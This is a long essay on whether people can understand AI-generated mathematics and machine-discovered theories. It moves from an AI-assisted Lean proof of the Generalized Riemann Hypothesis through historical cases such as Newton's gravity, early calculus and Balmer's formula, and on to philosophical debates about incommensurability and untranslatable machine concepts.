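Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, dated August 2026, describes five stages in the life of a proof. Someone generates the proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes a readable exposition. Other mathematicians then digest it, which means accepting it and using it in their own research. Finally, in what Tao calls canonicalization, the result reaches textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians used to pass through the early stages more or less together, because they could hardly generate or verify a long proof without understanding it. Tao expected AI to speed up generation and verification far more than the other stages, with "proof indigestion" as the result. He wrote that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough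 to explain, and three months later they did.

Mathematicians' difficulty absorbing such work had already begun in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because people could already read it. A Navier–Stokes proof came second because it was technically readable but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last, although Tao noted that it at least had a human author mathematicians could ask about it.

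The proof's inflated length made it look worse than it was. Alpöge's note put the written version at over 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim itself. Three days later, Alpöge called the length a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had made the document as long as he could because he found big numbers funny, and its real length was about 60,000 pages. He also guessed that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

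Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI (Jay, 2026). The volunteers' analysis was more useful, showing that only 6.6 per cent of the code belonged to the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, and many of those tools were established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

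Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, and a second edition of about 300,000 lines adds explanations for human readers. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the original and under three to read the short version. Nobody can follow mathematics that fast, but the comparison shows that most of the original's length came from the way Claude had written the proof rather than from the theorem itself. Jay estimated that the short version corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate was based on the 250,000-page joke, and the same calculation with 60,000 pages gives only about 310. The true page count could be much higher, because compact code probably packs more into each line.

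Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had started writing an exposition at once. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a working guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems, and had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality (the ceiling described above) and two smaller estimates that Rubinstein proves from known results. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. The case for the Riemann hypothesis does not depend on these, because Lean has checked a full proof, but anyone who reads only the guide has to take them on trust.

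A shorter account, Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), followed on 2 December. It builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein and needs the ceiling to hold only on average, and only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz shows that a zero off the line would still show up there. She finds a tidier form for the remaining estimate but does not derive the arithmetic bound it requires. Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians had readable accounts of how the ceiling leads to the hypothesis but were still working on why there is a ceiling.

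Expositions like these may not match the code they explain, a risk that Alpöge avoided by publishing only code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A Lean check does not verify the prose beside it, so when a full human account of the Riemann proof appears, somebody will have to read and judge it in the usual way.

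### Is an unread proof a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that human understanding, which they consider essential to a proof, was missing on 20 November. In *After Math* (2026), their response to the Navier–Stokes result, they distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. The two have usually gone together, because no one could produce a very complicated deduction without first having the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine proof must be both, so a machine-checked proof that nobody understands gives an answer but not a solution.

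In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede discuss the Riemann hypothesis and say that proofs have a special role because they free people from relying on one another's word. In principle, anyone can check a proof alone. By that standard, most mathematicians who accepted Alpöge's result in November were trusting a statement on a website.

By Hilbert's definition, however, Alpöge's file is a complete proof. Many mathematicians would say that a proof's purpose is to establish a theorem, and that this one does so better than most. De Toffoli and Duede don't dispute the certainty, but they do dispute whether certainty is enough. They call the Navier–Stokes formalization a genuine contribution because of its certainty, and they warn that the opposite failing, a grand idea with an incomplete proof, also blocks progress.

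Philosophers argued over much the same question fifty years ago, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Nobody could check the work by hand, and nobody has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that knowledge of the theorem therefore depends on the reliability of a machine. Since people can only learn from experience that a machine is reliable, he concluded that mathematics had become partly an experimental science. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that in some sense it always had been, so there was nothing new to worry about.

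Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend a different answer, which they take from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on her memory of proving a lemma that morning. She doesn't first test her memory with experiments, and relying on it doesn't make her theorem an empirical claim. Burge thought that Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning faster and they knew what it was doing at each point. This argument doesn't extend to a neural network, because nobody can say what reasoning it performs. Duede and Davey argue, however, that if a transparent proof checker verifies the network's output, people can gain mathematical knowledge from it, even when the proof is far too complex for any human to check.

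De Toffoli and Duede's argument fits the Riemann case almost perfectly. Duede is an author on both sides, but the two positions are compatible, because one can know that a theorem is true without having what he and De Toffoli call a solution. I also wouldn't read much into the point about trusting other people's word. Most mathematicians who cite Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through its proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun Sutherland's checks.

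A bigger difficulty for De Toffoli and Duede is what "intelligible" means. If people must have understood an argument before it counts as a proof, then Alpöge's file was not a proof in November but could become one later without any change. If the argument only has to be understandable, the file may have been a proof from the start, though nobody could tell at the time. Their claim is easier to defend as a claim about use. The many results that assume the hypothesis in the forms Alpöge proved became theorems as soon as the checks were done, but nobody can apply the method to another problem until someone understands it.

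The four-colour proof also has an advantage over the Riemann proof. Appel and Haken knew their strategy and left only the cases to the computer, whereas Maier wrote in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end. But every attempt to prove the four-colour theorem without a computer has failed, while the Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

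### A human framework that experts could not assess

Mathematicians had already met a human-made theory that almost none of them could follow. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. He claimed that it proves the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers without common factors such that *a* + *b* = *c*. The conjecture is that *c* is only rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. Mochizuki had worked largely alone for years, and his theory was a whole framework with its own methods and many objects that he had invented and named, such as "Hodge theaters".

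Specialists spent years on Mochizuki's proof. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix travelled to Kyoto for a week of discussions and concluded that a crucial step, the proof of Corollary 3.12, has a gap that small changes cannot repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating things it keeps separate as identical. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021. As of late 2025, a small circle of mathematicians accepted the proof, but most number theorists did not. By then Mochizuki was advocating formalizing the theory in Lean.

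Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof almost at once although nobody understood it, but they have not accepted Mochizuki's theory, which some people say they understand. A formal proof could end the dispute in Mochizuki's favour without anyone else learning what a Hodge theater is, because the abc conjecture is a statement about whole numbers that any mathematician can read. A failed attempt would settle less, since his supporters could say that the people who wrote the code had misunderstood him too. An unfamiliar framework can therefore be trusted for its consequences, provided that some of those consequences can be stated in terms people already understand.

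### New concepts or known ones?

The Riemann proof seems to build on human theories rather than a framework invented by AI. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems that connects distant parts of number theory. Humans also developed most of the tools in the code.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how much the proof mixes different fields of mathematics. He used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps join two different fields, also the highest share. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the numbers are rough, because the software relied largely on the names of files and results.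 He adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

Zador presents this as a surprise because Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that no one had connected before. The second possibility describes the proof fairly well. A theta lift is a standard operation, but mathematicians had apparently not thought of using a chain of them, growing with the size of the problem, in place of repeated zeros. The Lean community's statement mentions "new ideas" in the proof, and some number theorists are already discussing where they might lead. For now, these ideas amount to a new technique built from familiar concepts. No one had digested the proof when it appeared, and the chain of lifts may also be unfamiliar, but people who know what a theta lift is have a place to start.

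## Have scientists relied on theories before anyone understood them?

Scientists have often used a theory for decades, and sometimes for centuries, before anyone could say why it worked. In *The Analyst*, his 1734 attack on the calculus, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley observed that a sailor can steer by rules derived from astronomy and geometry without understanding the principles behind them. The sailor can *operate* the theory, applying its rules to get right answers, but he can't *explain why it holds*. An astronomer could explain it to him. But for a long time nobody could explain why Newton's law of gravity, the early calculus or Balmer's formula for hydrogen held, and arguably nobody can yet explain why quantum mechanics does.

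### Gravity without a cause

Isaac Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Under this law, any two bodies attract each other with a force that grows with their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Newton used it to account for the orbits of the planets, the motion of the moon and the tides, but he couldn't say what made bodies attract each other across empty space. In the 1713 edition of his *Principia*, he admitted that he had not found the cause and added, in Latin, "I feign no hypotheses."

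Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought this was a serious failing. Like many people at the time, he expected science to explain motion by contact, as when one gear pushes another, and he supposed that some kind of matter kept driving the planets towards the sun. After a weekly paper printed one of Leibniz's letters in 1712, Newton drafted a reply that quotes the objections at length. The Newton Project has transcribed the draft. Leibniz was willing to call gravity an occult quality if that meant nobody had discovered its mechanism yet. He objected to an attraction that had no mechanism at all, only a law that God had laid down, because then not even an angel could explain it.

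Newton answered that nobody had a mechanical explanation of inertia either, yet nobody called it a miracle. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* defends this reply on the grounds that Newton had seen how little mechanism could explain. He also compared himself to someone who learns a good deal about a clock by finding out how its wheels drive one another, without knowing why the weight that powers them falls.

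The gap lasted 228 years, until Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity described gravity as the curving of space-time in 1915. By then astronomers knew that Newton's law failed for Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns around the sun about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century faster than the law predicts. Einstein's theory explains the difference without the pushing matter that Leibniz had asked for, which physicists no longer think they need.

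### The increment that vanishes

Leibniz was less strict about his own mathematics. He and Newton each invented calculus, which deals with rates of change, and both versions relied on quantities that were hard to make sense of.

To find how fast *x*² grows, for example, Newton's method increases *x* by a small amount *o*. Then *x*² becomes *x*² + 2*xo* + *o*², an increase of 2*xo* + *o*². Dividing by *o* gives 2*x* + *o*. Then *o* vanishes, which leaves 2*x*, the right answer. Berkeley, who called these vanishing increments "the Ghosts of departed Quantities", pointed out that *o* has to be nonzero when the mathematician divides by it and zero when he discards it. He argued that anyone who takes back an assumption must also give up whatever he derived from it.

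Berkeley didn't dispute the results, and he tried to explain how bad reasoning could produce them, with the example of the tangent to the parabola *y*² = *px*. The usual calculation uses the rise of the curve, *dy*, instead of the slightly larger rise of the tangent. It also drops the term (*dy*)², which makes *dy* slightly too big. Berkeley showed that each error equals (*dy*)²/2*y*, so the two cancel. In his view the mathematicians had reached truth but not science, because they didn't know how they had got there. Bar-Ilan University's *George Berkeley* calls his argument circular, because he borrowed the true tangent from the ancient geometer Apollonius, and finding that tangent already amounts to calculating a derivative.

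His criticism did help to set people working on firmer foundations, among them Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis, according to the MAA (the Mathematical Association of America). The lasting repair came in the nineteenth century from Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass, who defined the answer as a limit. Anyone who wants 2*x* + *o* to be within a millionth of 2*x* need only choose an *o* smaller than a millionth, and *o* never has to be zero. (In the 1960s Abraham Robinson found a rigorous way to use infinitely small quantities after all.)

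Mathematicians used calculus for the 137 years between Leibniz's first paper on it, in 1684, and Cauchy's textbook of 1821. They ran into trouble in unusual cases. Leibniz and Leonhard Euler both thought that 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to ½, and others disagreed. With a definition of a limit, mathematicians could say that the series has no sum in the ordinary sense, because its running total keeps switching between 1 and 0.

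### A formula for hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which physicists call lines. They first looked for simple ratios between the lines, like those between musical overtones, but Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate, as MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, recounts. Four years later Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that worked:

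λ = *B* *n*²/(*n*² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength, *n* is a whole number 3 or greater, and *B* is a constant of about 364.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The formula gives the following wavelengths for the first three lines, shown beside the measurements by Anders Ångström that Balmer used.

| *n* | *n*²/(*n*² − 4) | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.1 | 656.21 |
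| 4 | 16/12 | 486.0 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 433.9 | 434.01 |

The calculated values are all too low by the same proportion, a little under 0.02 per cent, so the pattern is right but the constant is slightly off. Balmer used 364.56, and with that value the formula matched Ångström's measurements of four lines to about one part in 40,000.

Balmer then worked out where a fifth line should be, at about 397 nanometres. He had never heard of such a line and wondered whether the formula no longer held there. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach told him that other scientists had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet, and the formula fitted those too. In his 1885 paper, Balmer asked whether the formula held only for hydrogen, and he listed the wavelengths it predicted for lines still further into the ultraviolet so that observers could check them. He did not explain what happens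 inside hydrogen to produce the lines.

Niels Bohr supplied one 28 years later. Balmer had died in 1898, as the Linda Hall Library notes, and never heard of it. To see what Bohr added, it helps to turn Balmer's formula upside down and multiply by the speed of light *c*, which gives the frequency of the light instead of its wavelength:

ν = (4*c*/*B*)(1/2² − 1/*n*²)

The frequency is now a difference between two terms. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, treated each term as an energy. He pictured an electron circling a nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom emits no light while the electron stays in its orbit. When the electron drops from orbit *n* to orbit 2, the atom emits light whose frequency is the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, *h*. Bohr calculated that removing an electron from orbit *n* takes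 an energy of 2π²*me*⁴/(*n*²*h*²), where *m* and *e* are the electron's mass and charge. The frequency is therefore

ν = (2π²*me*⁴/*h*³)(1/2² − 1/*n*²)

This has the same form as Balmer's formula, but Bohr could calculate the number in front from three constants that physicists had measured in other experiments, rather than fitting it to the hydrogen lines. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The observed value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵, and the 6 per cent difference was within the uncertainty of those constants.

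Balmer had also suspected that hydrogen might have further series of lines, with 3² in place of the 4 in his formula, but he kept the same *B*. That would put the first line of the next series at about 833 nanometres. In Bohr's formula the equivalent of *B* changes as well, which correctly puts the line at about 1,875 nanometres. Walter Ritz had correctly predicted the series before Bohr, using regularities in other spectra and no model of the atom, and Friedrich Paschen had observed its first two lines by 1909.

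Bohr's model had a greater success in explaining a set of lines in the light of certain stars. Most physicists attributed the lines to hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The simplest version of his theory predicted that the constants for hydrogen and helium would differ by a factor of exactly 4. Measurements gave about 4.0016, and the discrepancy was too big to be experimental error. Bohr had assumed for convenience that the nucleus was infinitely heavy. When he used its real mass, the predicted factor matched the measurements.

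Even so, Bohr didn't think he had explained the spectrum. In a lecture in December 1913, he told physicists in Copenhagen that he had said nothing about how or why the atom emits light (the lecture opens Bohr (1922), *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution*). According to the electrodynamics of the day, a circling electron should radiate constantly and spiral into the nucleus. In the book's preface, he wrote that progress on the atom had so far tended to emphasise the "mysteries" of quantum theory more and more.

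### One set of calculations, several meanings

Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger replaced Bohr's orbits with a general theory, quantum mechanics, in 1925 and 1926. It describes a particle by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. The calculations work extremely well, and engineers rely on them for computer chips and medical scanners, but physicists have never agreed on what the wavefunction is. Bohr and Heisenberg held that a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. Einstein objected that physics should describe a reality that exists before any measurement.

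For the centenary of quantum mechanics, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask how they interpret the theory. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports 1,101 replies. The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of Bohr's and Heisenberg's views, came first with 36 per cent. Another 17 per cent preferred approaches that treat the wavefunction as information. Fifteen per cent chose "many worlds", in which every possible result happens in some branch of the universe, and 7 per cent chose a theory in which waves guide particles along definite paths. Only 24 per cent thought their own choice was correct, and the rest called it adequate or merely useful.

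Asked about the wavefunction itself, 47 per cent of respondents called it a mathematical tool, 36 per cent said it represents something real, at least in part, and 8 per cent said it describes beliefs. Most of the researchers who got the email didn't answer, so the exact shares may not hold for physicists in general, but the split is too wide to be an accident of who replied. The disagreement also doesn't look likely to end as older physicists retire, since CERN Courier (2025) found the same diversity of views at every career stage.

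When electrons pass a barrier with two slits, they build up a striped pattern on a screen. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of the *Nature* article, reports answers to the question of whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits. Of the respondents, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 48 per cent said the question was meaningless, though all of them would calculate the same pattern.

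This gap has existed for a century. Physicists have still been able to find limits of quantum mechanics, such as its inability to describe gravity, and three-quarters of those who replied expect a more complete theory to replace it. Arguments about what the theory means have also led to experiments. In the 1960s John Bell devised tests for pairs of entangled particles. The results rule out any account in which particles have definite properties all along and respond only to their immediate surroundings.

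### What would be missing with a machine's theory?

The people in these four cases could do much more than Berkeley's sailor, so their success doesn't show that people could use an AI's theory in the same way and wait for the explanation. They could write the theory down, see roughly what followed from it, and find where it failed. By de Regt's test, Newton's gravity was intelligible from the start, because anyone who grasps that the sun's pull weakens with distance can see that the outer planets will move more slowly. They lacked only the reason the theory held, and the critics could say exactly what was missing. Berkeley named the step at which *o* turns from something into nothing, an objection that someone who couldn't follow the framework could not have made.

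How many of these abilities people would keep depends on the form of the machine's theory. If it is a short formula, they can use it without knowing why it works, as Balmer could with his 1885 formula for hydrogen's spectral lines and physicists can with the machine-found formula for clumps of dark matter. If it exists only in the parameters of a neural network, people can still ask it the kinds of questions it was trained on. But they would have trouble applying it to other kinds of problems, whereas Newton's readers could use his law of gravity for tides as well as planets.

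Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets in many solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were accurate, including in solar systems that weren't in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each moment. This should have been easy if the network had learned anything like Newton's law, but the forces it produced were inaccurate. When the researchers looked for a formula to describe those forces, they got nonsensical laws that changed with the sample of solar systems. The network contained no single law of gravity that anyone could extract and apply to other problems, such as the tides.

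Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that this was partly due to the first network's design. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels stood for neighbouring places. The researchers used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They also varied how much of a planet's past the network could use. With a long stretch of past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. With only a short stretch, it came to represent the force, because under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the last two if the time steps are small enough.

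So a network can arrive at a law that people would recognise. But Liu and colleagues could tell whether a network was fitting ellipses or calculating forces because they already knew Kepler's and Newton's laws. With a law that nobody has discovered yet, both kinds of network would predict well, and researchers would have no known law to compare them with.

People could still tell from wrong predictions that such a theory had failed, but they would find it much harder to work out why. Bohr could explain the factor of 4.0016 because he knew every assumption he had made and could identify the one about the nucleus as the source of the error. Someone with only an opaque model would see a discrepancy of four parts in ten thousand and not know whether it came from the measurements, the training data or the theory.

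### Did the gaps close because people kept working?

Mathematicians came to understand the calculus they were already using more or less through persistence. They had everything they needed to define a limit, but it took them a long time to see that they needed to and how. Persistence explains less about how physicists came to understand Balmer's 1885 formula for hydrogen. However hard Balmer had thought about it, he couldn't have derived it as Bohr later did, because nobody had yet discovered the electron, Planck's constant or the atomic nucleus. Physicists found all three while working on other problems. Nobody ever found the kind of mechanism Leibniz wanted for gravity, and the gap between using the theory and understanding it closed when Einstein changed what there was to explain. Very capable people have worked on quantum mechanics for a hundred years without closing that gap.

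The work also depended on people having a theory they could read. Newton's law and Balmer's formula each fit on one line, so anyone could copy them out and look for a reason behind them. If a machine's theory could not be written in a readable form, people might have only its predictions to start from. Balmer had no more than that when he started from four measured wavelengths, but the pattern behind them turned out to be very simple.

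These four theories are also famous because they turned out well. Scientists have used others that predicted well and were false, so a list of successes can't show how often an unexplained theory is eventually explained. The list does give some idea of how long an explanation can take. Three of the four theories were explained, after 28, 137 and 228 years, so if an AI system produced a successful theory and nobody could explain it ten years later, that alone would be no sign that nobody ever could.

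## Could a machine's theory be untranslatable into human concepts?

Leibniz could object to Newton's theory of gravity because he understood what Newton was claiming. People would find it harder to object to or use a machine's theory if its basic terms had no counterpart in any human language. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about whether one group of human scientists can have terms with no counterpart in another group's language, and much of their work also applies to machines.

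### Kuhn, Feyerabend and the word "planet"

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each described some rival theories as *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn at first used "incommensurability" for several kinds of difference between theories. Rival schools disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, as Leibniz and Newton did about whether a theory of gravity had to explain its cause. Kuhn held that once Newton's theory had won, physicists stopped considering that question scientific until general relativity revived it. He also thought that scientists weigh accuracy, simplicity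 and scope differently, and that no formula can settle who is right. A machine with a vast memory might gain little from simplicity, so people and machines could prefer different theories even if they agreed on every measurement.

Concepts change too. As a graduate student in the 1940s, Kuhn thought parts of Aristotle's physics were nonsense until he realised that the word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Feyerabend's example was the sentence "The ball fell down." To a medieval follower of Aristotle, it meant that the ball's impetus had pushed it towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled it. Feyerabend concluded that predictions from two such theories can't strictly contradict each other, even when they seem to. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) wrote that he had used the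 term "incommensurability" more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims about it.

Kuhn spent much of the rest of his life narrowing the idea. The philosopher Howard Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how he dropped the disputes about standards and kept a thesis about translation. By 1983 he was claiming only that a small group of terms, defined through one another, resists translation, while most of the words that the two theories share keep their meaning. The trouble comes from clashing classifications, as with the word "planet":

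| Body | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | a planet | not a planet |
| Moon | a planet | not a planet |
| Mars | a planet | a planet |
| Earth | not a planet | a planet |

For Ptolemy, planets go round the earth, and for Copernicus they go round the sun. Kuhn held that two kinds in the same classification can overlap only if one contains the other. All dogs are mammals, for example, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's both include Mars, but neither group contains the other, so an astronomer can't add Copernicus's kind to Ptolemy's classification without expecting Mars to circle both the earth and the sun. "Planets orbit the sun" is true in Copernicus's vocabulary but makes no sense in Ptolemy's, where the sun is a planet.

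A modern reader can easily follow both meanings, which seems to show that the word is translatable. The philosopher Donald Davidson teased Kuhn about this, calling him brilliant at using the language of science after a revolution to describe the science before it. Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) replies that only the special vocabulary of each theory is untranslatable into that of the other. English contains both vocabularies, so people can use it to discuss Ptolemy's term even though nobody can define that term within Copernicus's astronomy.

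English contains both vocabularies because people learned them and added them to the language. They could add a machine's vocabulary too, if anyone could learn it.

### Learning without translating

Kuhn believed that people could learn what they could not translate. He thought nobody could express Aristotle's argument against the possibility of a vacuum in Newton's vocabulary, however much they added to it, but he had come to understand the argument himself. He once described this kind of historical work as a special sort of translation, but later retracted that and called it language learning, in which the historian becomes bilingual and keeps the two vocabularies apart.

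Some terms have to be learned together. Phlogiston chemists called phlogiston a "principle", and modern chemistry has no equivalent for "principle" or for "element" as they used it. A student of their chemistry has to learn all three words together by seeing how those chemists used them.

Critics thought it incoherent to claim to understand something untranslatable. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, answers that translation relates one language to another, whereas understanding relates a person to a language. Children, for example, learn their first language with nothing to translate it into. The philosopher Peter Achinstein objected that scientists don't learn a new theory as infants learn to talk, because somebody explains most of its terms in words they already know. Sankey largely accepts this, since rival scientists share an ordinary language and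 have only a limited new vocabulary to learn, although some of it may make sense only in use.

Kuhn's experience is encouraging, but he had advantages that someone interpreting a machine's theory may lack. He was reading a human author who wrote about falling stones and growing plants in a language that scholars already knew. A neural network's internal variables come with no text or teacher to explain them. A language model shares a language with its users and might be able to teach them, but only experiments can show how well people learn this way.

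Incommensurable theories can still be compared. Kuhn pointed out that a square's side and diagonal have no common unit, yet anyone can compare their lengths as precisely as they like. Sankey explains that two theories' terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Dephlogisticated air" often referred to the gas that Lavoisier called oxygen, so he and the phlogiston theorists could disagree about the same gas. The astronomies of Ptolemy and Copernicus both predict where Mars will be on a given night, and observers can check which prediction is closer.

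The same method would work on some machine theories. The Columbia software that analyzed video of a double pendulum predicted video frames, and anyone could compare those with a physicist's predictions without knowing what the software's variables meant. But people can't compare a claim about an internal variable with any claim of their own if nobody knows what the variable refers to.

### Could anyone recognise a wholly foreign theory?

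Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that it makes no sense to speak of a system of concepts that is completely untranslatable into ours. He starts from the idea that people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. If translation failed completely, he asks, what would show that the other party had a language at all? An interpreter wouldn't help, because if a Saturnian claimed to be translating for a Plutonian, people on Earth couldn't tell whether the Saturnian was really translating.

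Davidson rejects the idea that something nobody can translate could still count as a scheme because it organises the world or fits the evidence. To organise a closet is to arrange the things in it, so anyone who finds that two languages organise the world differently must already be able to pick out the same things in both. And a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so a foreign scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thinks we have no grasp of truth that is independent of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half translates the German sentence, so nobody could complete such a statement for a sentence they couldn't translate.

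Davidson then considers partial failures of translation. If a friend calls a ketch a yawl (a similar sailing boat), he may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things to begin working out what they mean. Some disagreements will remain, but Davidson holds that no evidence can force anyone to attribute them to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

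In his 1990 article Sankey replies that people often recognise a code before they break it. Sperm whale calls may be an example. *Xeno-Interpretability*, by Pierucci and colleagues, notes that researchers have found combinations and patterns of rhythm in the calls that vary with context, though much of what the calls do remains unknown. Sankey also accuses Davidson of assuming that an idea has no content unless there is a test for it. A totally untranslatable language might exist even if nobody could ever identify one. He also thinks it unwise to assume that a theory is mostly true in order to interpret it, because many successful theories have turned out to be false.

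A hypothetical machine that keeps an unstable flame burning can show how much of Davidson's argument applies to machines. It predicts each flare-up from sensor readings, adjusts the fuel in time to prevent it, and stores strings of symbols that nobody can interpret. Engineers can check the predictions against the sensors, so translation hasn't failed completely. But the machine's success doesn't prove that the strings express a theory, any more than a thermostat's success proves that it has a theory of heat.

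Engineers could get better evidence by copying one of the strings into a second machine. If that machine could then control a kind of flame it had never encountered, the string would have to carry information about flames. Experiments have already produced similar evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work by Kottur and colleagues in which AI agents trained together developed codes that people found hard to interpret but that let the agents do their task almost perfectly. The researchers could tell that the agents were communicating because they knew the task and saw the agents succeed at it.

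But tests like these also begin to reveal what the symbols mean. If one string always comes before a flare-up, and the machine misses the flare-up when engineers delete the string, they will soon read it as "about to flare". So Davidson seems right that people could hardly gather evidence that something was a theory of flames without starting to interpret it, and it is unlikely that anyone will identify a completely foreign theory. But neither this point nor his argument about ketches and yawls rules out a theory whose predictions people can read but whose central terms they can translate only roughly.

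### Alien concepts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, also worry that some machine concepts may be untranslatable. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the concepts available to a machine with those available to the person interpreting it. Some machine concepts fall outside the human set only because nobody has explained them yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for those that are effectively untranslatable into human terms.

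Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call these concepts fundamentally incomprehensible to people, which conflates being untranslatable with being impossible to learn. By Kuhn's account, Aristotle's physics can't be translated into Newton's terms, yet historians have learned it. People might likewise be able to learn a machine concept that has no translation.

They also do not offer an example. Instead they propose an opposing conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form claims this for most of what is important. They suggest that one general intelligence can perhaps understand any other, just as one general-purpose computer can simulate any other.

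The conjecture is stated without argument and covers only intelligences within an undefined "explanatory complexity class". It also raises an older dispute about whether human minds have permanent limits. For now, it is mainly something interpretability researchers need to be true, because they can't explain a model to anyone if most of the concepts that drive its behaviour are alien.

### Counting the distinctions

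Pierucci and colleagues think language models may well contain such concepts, which they call *xeno-representations*. These are distinctions that a model stably represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They support this view partly with a counting argument.

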